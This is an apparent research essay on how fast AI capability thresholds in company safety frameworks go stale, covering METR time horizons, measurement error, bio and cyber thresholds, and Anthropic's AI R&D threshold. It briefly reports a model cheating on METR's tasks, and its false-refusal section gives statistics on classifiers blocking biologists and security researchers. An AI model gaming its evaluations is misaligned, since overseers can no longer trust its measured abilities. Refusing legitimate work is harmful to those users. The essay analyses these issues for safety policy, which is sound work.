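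The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long a model works alone. The model's success rate of one half is an average across tasks of that length, and its results on individual tasks vary. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were also new to each project, and someone who already knew it would usually have been faster.

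### How fast time horizons have grown

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the estimate in January with more tasks, including twice as many that take a person eight hours or longer. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. But for models since 2023 it was 131 days on the new tasks, down from 165 on the old ones, and for models since 2024 it was 89 days, down from 109. The old and new estimates used mostly the same models, so much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks.

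The 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short, because in March METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled about every three and a half months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November, from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

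### How long a threshold lasts

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(time ÷ doubling time). Setting the result equal to the threshold and solving for time gives:

time to crossing = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of one hour and the threshold is eight hours. The model's successors have to double the horizon three times to reach it:

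| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 8 hours | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | 21 months | 3.3 times |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 13 months | 7 times |
| 3.5 months (nine months to January 2026) | 10.5 months | 11 times |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 9 months | 17 times |

If capability doubles every three and a half months, the system will cross the threshold six weeks before a yearly review. At the old, slower rate, the review would have come well before the crossing.

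Raising a threshold from 8-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks makes it last only one doubling time longer. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, a threshold that has to last a full year must start at 11 times the present level. It can't always be set that high, because a threshold is supposed to take effect before harm begins, and reviewing less often doesn't make long tasks any safer. If models are already close to the dangerous level, the only remedy is to review more often.

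Some procedures that worked for other machines would be far too slow for AI at this pace. Governments took 21 months to agree on Germany's higher speed limit for automated cars. Over the same period, an AI time horizon that doubles every three and a half months grows 64-fold.

### Other measures of the pace

METR's estimates depend on a couple of hundred tasks, so it helps to compare them with a broader measure. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The highest score to date rises by a fairly constant number of points a year, so dividing the points left before a threshold by that yearly rate gives approximately how many years remain until a model crosses it.

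Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and found that two straight lines fitted the record scores better than one. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's estimate is that progress became 1.85 times as fast, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The interval is wide because only 17 models had set a record.

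The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general speed-up than it looks.

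Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated a second time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

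nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, offers a calmer reading: OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, and Anthropic simply did so a year later. The disagreement matters for thresholds. A single step up to a faster rate shortens their life once. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, each new threshold will last a shorter time than the one before.

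*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's measurements of pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text, for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A threshold set 0.1 below the best model's loss in 2025 would have lasted about four and a half years at the earlier rate, but would last less than eight months at the new one.

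OpenAI's models may not have become more capable at anything like that rate. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The capability indexes do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers suggested on 5 December that one reason may be that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

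In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for the fall itself, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, much of the steep section reflects OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake.

### Jumps

Fast but steady growth in AI capability shortens the time a threshold stays useful by a predictable amount, so people can schedule earlier reviews. A jump is harder to deal with because people can't tell from the capability level before it that the threshold is close.

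AI capability jumped when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Epoch AI later fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their trend was about 4.7 points above the other, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the earlier pace of 6 points a year. The trend for reasoning models then rose by 14 points a year.

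Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, also beat the trend. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave it a score of 174, six points above the 168 expected from the trend, or about five months of progress. But the score was just inside Epoch's 90% range for the next record, which ran from 164.5 to 174.1. That range is as wide as eight months of growth, so even a reliable trend gives only a rough date for when AI will cross a threshold.

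A model can also improve sharply in one skill while staying close to the trend overall. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% on a software engineering benchmark run by the AI data company Mercor, and the next best model scored 45.3%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that this was the largest gap the company had recorded between successive leading models. On Epoch's index, the same model was only half a point above the trend.

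Suppose a developer had put a threshold at 60% on Mercor's benchmark and an alarm at 50%, which leaves a safety margin of ten points. No model had set off the alarm before Fable 5, and Fable 5 passed both levels at once. If every release adds the same number of points, and that number is larger than the margin, then:

chance of passing the threshold with no earlier alarm = (jump − margin) ÷ jump

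An alarm set 10 points below a threshold can fail when each new model scores 20 points higher than the last. If the last model before the alarm is equally likely to score anywhere within 20 points below it, the next model will cross the threshold without warning half the time. A margin of 20 points would always give a warning.

Developers can make the jumps in capability between reviews smaller by testing unfinished versions of a model during training. Outsiders see only the releases, so if a law depends on testing released models, the jumps between those tests will be larger than the jumps between the developer's own.

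### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers have argued about sudden jumps in AI ability since 2022, when Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, which nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers.

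If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 50% of the time, it gets all ten right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it solves the problem 11% of the time, at 90% it solves it 35% of the time, and at 98% it solves it 82% of the time. A test that scores only complete solutions therefore shows almost no progress and then a steep rise, even though the model's accuracy at each step improves gradually.

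Schaeffer's argument helps with prediction, since partial scores can give early warning. But a threshold usually concerns the whole task. Someone planning an attack gains little from a model that gets nine steps out of ten right, unless they can do the tenth themselves, so the sudden rise in complete solutions may be what matters.

METR's results since then suggest that the average over many realistic tasks is much easier to predict than success at any one of them. Barry compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, on the six public tasks that the older model did not always complete. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task that involved training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, rose from 0% to 83% on another, and stayed at 0% on a third. Six tasks are a small sample, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Still, a threshold tied to one dangerous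 task could be crossed between two releases while the average rises as expected.

### Errors in the measurement

The lifetime formula also depends on the present level, which METR can estimate only roughly. In January it put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper end is 2.3 times the estimate, or about four months of progress at one doubling every 3.5 months. On the older tasks, the upper end had been 4.4 times the estimate, or more than seven months of progress. An eight-hour threshold lies within both intervals, so models might already have crossed it.

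METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Barry calculated that four-fifths of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, this probably inflates the horizons of the best models. His results for Opus 4.6 show how much the analysis matters:

| Method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
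|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Only the first of these would put the model above an eight-hour threshold. Barry warned readers not to rely heavily on the corrected figures, but using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice from the start.

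The standard method can also give a model a lower estimate when its results improve. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. A rule that used the 50% horizon would treat a more reliable model as less capable.

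Cheating causes even larger errors. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, or 16 months of progress.

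A safety margin for a time horizon has to cover measurement error, jumps in capability, and growth between tests. Suppose a developer tests every three months and allows 1.2 doublings for measurement error and one for a jump. Growth over three months adds almost 0.9, for a total of about 3.1 doublings, so the developer would have to set the alarm for an eight-hour threshold at about one hour.

If the developer combined the allowances for measurement error and jumps the way engineers at the North Anna reactor combined independent errors, it would set the alarm at an hour and a half. Either way, the alarm would go off long before most models were dangerous, so the developer would have to accept many false alarms. Those engineers needed a gap of only a few percent.

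### When the tests run out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them or rule anything out. METR's suite became saturated soon after its expansion. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described it as nearly saturated. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours and only five of 16 hours or more. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

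The next month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's ability, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR instead judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, partly using a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and thought it probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

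That judgment was reasonable, but it is weaker than a test result because it rests on the trend, weaknesses that testers happened to notice, and the developer's private evidence. Tests of biological and cyber abilities have had the same problem.

The longer tasks that METR introduced in November again raise the limit on what its suite can measure. But if the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every three and a half months, making the suite's longest useful tasks four times as long extends its life by only seven months. Someone also has to invent and check those tasks, and paying people to spend weeks on each one is expensive.

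### Work that is hard to check

These trends mostly cover work a computer can score, which is the best reason not to read too much into them. In November METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

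Even in programming, work that passes a test may not be good enough to use. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests. METR (2026) also cautions that some tasks are worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, while the usual figures use a 50% success rate.

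Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Better models help people with at least some real work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, models released four months apart, and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But a program's running time is easy to measure, so the pilot is weak evidence about work that depends on judgment.

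If models' time horizons on hard-to-check work are a quarter of METR's figures but grow at the same rate, models reach a given threshold two doublings later, which is only seven months at the recent pace. If the horizons also grow half as fast, models take twice as long to reach any threshold on such work. Researchers have much better evidence that these horizons are shorter than that they grow more slowly, because they have only just begun to give models this kind of work and score it.

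## Company thresholds for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks

METR's time horizons describe how well a model does technical work in general. AI companies tie many of their safeguards to narrower abilities, especially helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They publish these rules in safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve companies with a framework use capability thresholds.

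### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each area of danger, High and Critical. A new model goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI describes a dangerous ability in words. A model is High in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
2. Specialists write automatic tests as a proxy for that ability. OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that a model may have it, and calls this score an "indicative threshold".
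3. Testers run a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, because an attacker would also try to get the most out of it.
4. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies.
5. If the model is High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If the model is Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

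The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. A high test score only starts a discussion at OpenAI, whereas a stock exchange halts trading as soon as the index falls far enough. A discussion is reasonable when the score is such an indirect proxy, but it also lets the company explain away a result it doesn't like.

The test scores are useful only if testers get the model's best performance. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Such omissions make a model look safer than it is, so OpenAI treats any single test result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

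### How the three companies word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover much of the same ground as OpenAI's framework, with some important differences:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make and use a potentially catastrophic weapon | High: meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
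| New biological or chemical weapons | The model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Critical: an expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could do all the work on a threat without people | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

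*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes an emerging consensus among developers that the main biological threshold is whether a model can help non-experts with biological weapons. All three companies use some version of this threshold.

Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave a lot to judgment. OpenAI narrows them a little by defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks only dangers it can measure, and in 2025 it moved nuclear weapons to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

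The companies also have to say what they compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. These fixed baselines stop small steps from adding up unnoticed. If five successive models each make a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, no single release looks dramatic, but the fifth model makes the novice 7.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first model.

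A fixed baseline can also make a threshold too restrictive. If another company already offers the same help without safeguards, blocking it in one more model prevents little harm. Google DeepMind may take this into account when it judges whether a release is acceptable. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in that situation if it announces the change, believes overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other company. These exceptions are realistic, but they let companies lower their standards in response to the least careful developer.

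### Early warnings and retesting

Anthropic's original policy allowed for growth between tests. The company had to retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Its tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. After fourfold growth, the new model would still need at least 1.5 times as much to reach it.

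The arithmetic behind the sixfold buffer was sound, but Anthropic could not measure the buffer. In 2024 it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold gap, and that its methods could not predict such gaps with confidence. It replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the test results.

Anthropic also had to retest after three months of improvements that did not come from more compute. It extended this to six months because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Better tests are worth waiting for, but waiting is now riskier. Time horizons grew 1.8-fold in six months when they doubled every seven months, and they will grow 3.3-fold if they double every three and a half.

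The current policy has no fixed interval of this kind. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from testing at fixed intervals. Its first framework, from May 2024, called for tests after every sixfold increase in compute or every three months of fine-tuning. Its staff now check each new version for meaningful gains in capability after the later stages of training, and repeat the full assessment if those gains could undermine the company's reasons for considering the model acceptable.

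The company's alert thresholds are meant to warn staff when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. A model that reaches an alert threshold has not necessarily reached the critical level, but staff must work out how close it is and plan a response.

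Google DeepMind may move an alert on its own judgment if it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. It may also adjust the alert, or test more often, if fast progress has made the safety margin too small. The owner of the Fort Calhoun reactor raised a trip setting that was triggered too easily, but unlike Google DeepMind, it had to show its calculations to a regulator first.

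In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which covers significant harm that falls short of severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed the earlier response but noted that the framework does not explain how significant and severe harm differ. The distinction may be hard to make. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company called its estimates of harm from such weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

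### Why a pass proves so little

In a rule-out test, a score below a set mark is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how well models without the ability do on the same test.

Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A model with that ability would pass a written biology test 99% of the time, while early models without it pass only 5% of the time. If the new model fails the test, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to about 0.1%, and the company can release it with some confidence.

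A few years later, models know far more biology, and even those that could not guide a novice pass the test 95% of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 10% to 10.4%, so the testers learn almost nothing. A failed test would reassure them, but few models now fail.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had given it confidence that the models were safe to release. Its tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, but it expected that to change soon.

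### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

The following month Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold for helping people who have basic technical training, though it had not established this.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force made this the natural decision. It allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so doubt about the distance was a reason to use stronger safeguards. If the policy had required stronger safeguards only after someone had proved the danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with the ordinary ones.

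Anthropic's evidence included an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. According to METR, the company had used such trials on the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They measure the danger more directly than a quiz does, because they test what people can do with the model's answers, but their results are often unclear.

Suppose people without the model average 25 points out of 100 for a written plan, and people with it average 50. The uplift is then 2. Before the trial, the company had decided to treat an uplift below 1.5 as reassuring and one above 2.5 as dangerous. With ten people in each group, and individual scores that typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 points. If 25 is the right average for the unaided group, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.7, so the trial can't rule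 out either a reassuring or a dangerous uplift. The company would need 40 people in each group to halve the margin.

The thresholds can be faulty. If the unaided group averages 25 out of 100, the aided group can score at most four times as high, so a danger threshold of 5 times could never be reached. The unaided group's tools also improve every year, because ordinary search engines now include AI. This lowers the measured uplift even if the model has become more dangerous. To compare its model with the tools of 2021, a company would ideally recruit participants and give them only those tools, which is hard to arrange.

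Anthropic loosened one part of its stronger standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. From 14 May, the security rules no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request, than through a stolen copy. That reasoning makes sense for this particular threat, but Anthropic will struggle to persuade outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

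Newer models made the testing problem worse. Anthropic reported saturation in its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and later models. It had similar trouble with its threshold for automated AI research, writing that ruling out that a model had reached it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

By then it hardly mattered whether each new model had crossed the threshold for helping novices, and it was more useful to ask whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, and no plausible test result would let it remove them from a more capable model.

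### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI went through the same change in biology over about a year. According to METR, OpenAI rated its o1-preview model a medium risk because it could help experts plan the use of known threats. OpenAI later found that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. In June 2025 it announced that it was preparing for models that might rate High in biology, and it gave its first High rating that year as a precaution.

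Its view of cyberattacks changed even faster:

| Date | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | No model is capable enough to pose a severe risk |
| December 2025 | Plan as though each new model could be High |
| February 2026 | Treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical |

The rise in its models' scores on one test shows why OpenAI stopped waiting for proof. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The odds of success rose between eight and nine times, from about 0.37 to about 3.2. Another increase in the odds of the same proportion would take the score to 96%, leaving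 almost no room to measure further gains. The second model was built for coding, so part of the increase probably reflects specialisation.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first finding about Astra, then an unreleased model, the day after the company reached it. *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, reported that OpenAI had concluded from further evidence that Astra could, given the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put at this level.

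In this case the precaution was right, and OpenAI could confirm it quickly. A company can show that a model is dangerous much more easily in cybersecurity than in biology, because testers can let a model attack real software inside an isolated network and see whether it gets in, but they cannot let a novice build a real biological weapon. A precautionary rating in biology may therefore never be confirmed.

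The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising the update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

By then OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run and much other work involving Astra were still on hold. Some training and testing of the model continued under new security controls, which fits the framework only if those controls count as the Critical standard that OpenAI had not yet written. When the threshold was reached, the only response OpenAI had chosen in advance was to stop and work out what to do.

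### Anthropic's new wording for novel weapons

Once a company assumes that its best models can help novices, the next threshold up is the one that matters. Anthropic's next threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons, and the company changed the threshold's wording in May 2026.

In 2025, a model met the threshold if it could substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme with expert teams, such as by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or lowering technical barriers. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A well-funded team could then use it to carry out the whole process for a weapon whose effects might be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

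Anthropic said it made the revision to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company regards it as a clarification rather than a substantive change.

I think it is more than that. A model that makes an expert team twice as fast but leaves it dependent on a rare specialist would arguably have crossed the 2025 threshold, but it would not cross the new one. The new wording is stricter in one respect, though, because the team it describes has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, less than many state programmes have. The new threshold is also easier to reason about, since it identifies the bottleneck that keeps such weapons rare. But it isn't obviously easier to test, because nobody can run a trial in which a model replaces a leading weapons specialist.

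If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. This would bring the filters closer to advanced biology, where most people asking questions are legitimate researchers. Anthropic will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise governments on detecting them. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger protection against theft at this level, but does not commit to doing so alone.

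### False refusals

Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Attackers are so rare among users that most of the people that even an accurate classifier blocks are ordinary users.

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to make a weapon, and a classifier stops 95% of these conversations and wrongly stops 0.5% of the others. In ten million conversations, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless for every dangerous one.

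False refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles dangerous work, so an average rate of 0.5% can hide a much higher rate for them. If biologists have 1% of the conversations and get 80% of the false refusals, the classifier blocks 40,000 of their 100,000 harmless conversations, or two in five. Everyone else gets a false refusal about once in a thousand conversations. A company that tracks only the average could believe its filter is working well while biologists are giving up on the model.

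Security researchers have a similar problem, because they need to find a computer system's flaws before an attacker does, and their requests can look the same as an attacker's. OpenAI wants its models to help defenders find and fix flaws, so a filter that blocked all such requests would remove one of the models' main benefits.

Whether a precautionary safeguard is worth these costs depends on how likely the danger is:

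break-even chance = cost of the safeguard ÷ (expected harm without it × share of harm it prevents)

Suppose a filter costs $100 million a year, including the value of the research it delays, and would prevent half the harm from a dangerous model. If a dangerous model without the filter would cause $10 billion of expected harm a year, the filter is worth using once the chance that the model is dangerous reaches 2%. The testers in the earlier example, who put that chance at 10.4%, should therefore use it. If the expected harm is only $1 billion, the threshold rises to 20% and they should leave the filter off. A tenfold error in estimating harm therefore reverses the decision, and the companies' estimates could easily be wrong by that much.

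This is a good argument for precaution when the possible harm is catastrophic, but a weaker one for applying the same filter to every question about microbes. Anthropic's policy commits it to classifiers at least as robust as its first ones and to maintaining or strengthening its safeguards. The company has to act if the safeguards become too loose, but the policy sets no limit on false refusals and doesn't require a review if the safeguards become too restrictive.

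Some of the burden falls on the developer. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its most capable models took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and said its new security controls had seriously delayed research. Google DeepMind recommends only a moderate level of security for models that cross its cyber threshold, because it expects automated defences to improve and thinks stronger protection would probably hold back innovation too much.

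### Less restricted access for vetted users

A company can reduce false refusals by checking who is asking and relaxing the filter only for trusted users. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefits of their intended use, then adjust the standard safeguards for those who passed. Its policy now includes exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users. OpenAI's framework also lets the company argue that a release is safe because of who gets access.

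Anthropic put this into practice with its releases of November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model and equally capable, but they differ in what they are allowed to output. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations that work on biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. The company therefore no longer has to find a single limit that suits both virologists and anonymous users.

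Vetting helps because it makes attackers rarer. If they are a hundred times rarer among vetted users than among the general public, the classifier in the earlier example would stop more than 50,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. A filter that was barely justified for the public would then clearly not be justified for vetted users, and the company could rely more on monitoring how they use the model.

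But a company that vets an organisation learns little about each person who later logs in. An attacker could steal an account, and an employee could misuse one. Vetted users are also more likely than strangers to have the skills and equipment needed to act on a dangerous answer, so each mistake could do more damage. Exemptions for particular kinds of work would limit that damage better than removing all the filters, since a team that studies vaccines may not need help with hacking.

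Vetting also favours applicants who can document their work and wait for approval, such as large drug companies. A graduate student, a small laboratory or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have equally good reasons for wanting access but less documentation to show a reviewer. If the AI company turns them down or takes months to answer, they can only use the public model, which wrongly refuses some legitimate requests.

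## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The biological and cyber thresholds concern what an outsider might do with a model. Another covers what models do inside Anthropic, where staff use them to build the next ones. If AI does enough of that work, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test them, and models could pass all the other thresholds in quick succession. Anthropic has changed this threshold five times since 2023, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met the threshold.

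### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation but none for speeding up AI research. Autonomous replication and adaptation is roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Testers used sample tasks, and the standard was work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

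In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic had decided that models at that level did not need its ASL-3 protections. It said it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. The same version of its policy added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development.

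In March 2025 the company split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. According to GovAI, Anthropic's working test for the upper level was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, kept this test and dropped the lower level.

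Readers then pointed out that "two years in one" could mean doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic explained that it meant the progress of AI. On its website it described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, though in the policy's own changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". It revised the threshold again in July. There are now two ways to meet it:

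1. Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. Automated research must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

A higher bar makes this kind of limit looser, since AI can do more before the limit takes effect.

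| Date | What would meet the threshold | What happened to the bar |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Starting point |
| October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development | Rose for autonomy, which became a checkpoint, and moved to research |
| March 2025 | Automating an entry-level researcher (lower level) or dramatically speeding up progress (upper level) | Became more specific |
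| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Rose, because the lower level disappeared |
| April 2026 | The same, measured by AI capability | Rose for anyone who had read it as researchers' productivity |
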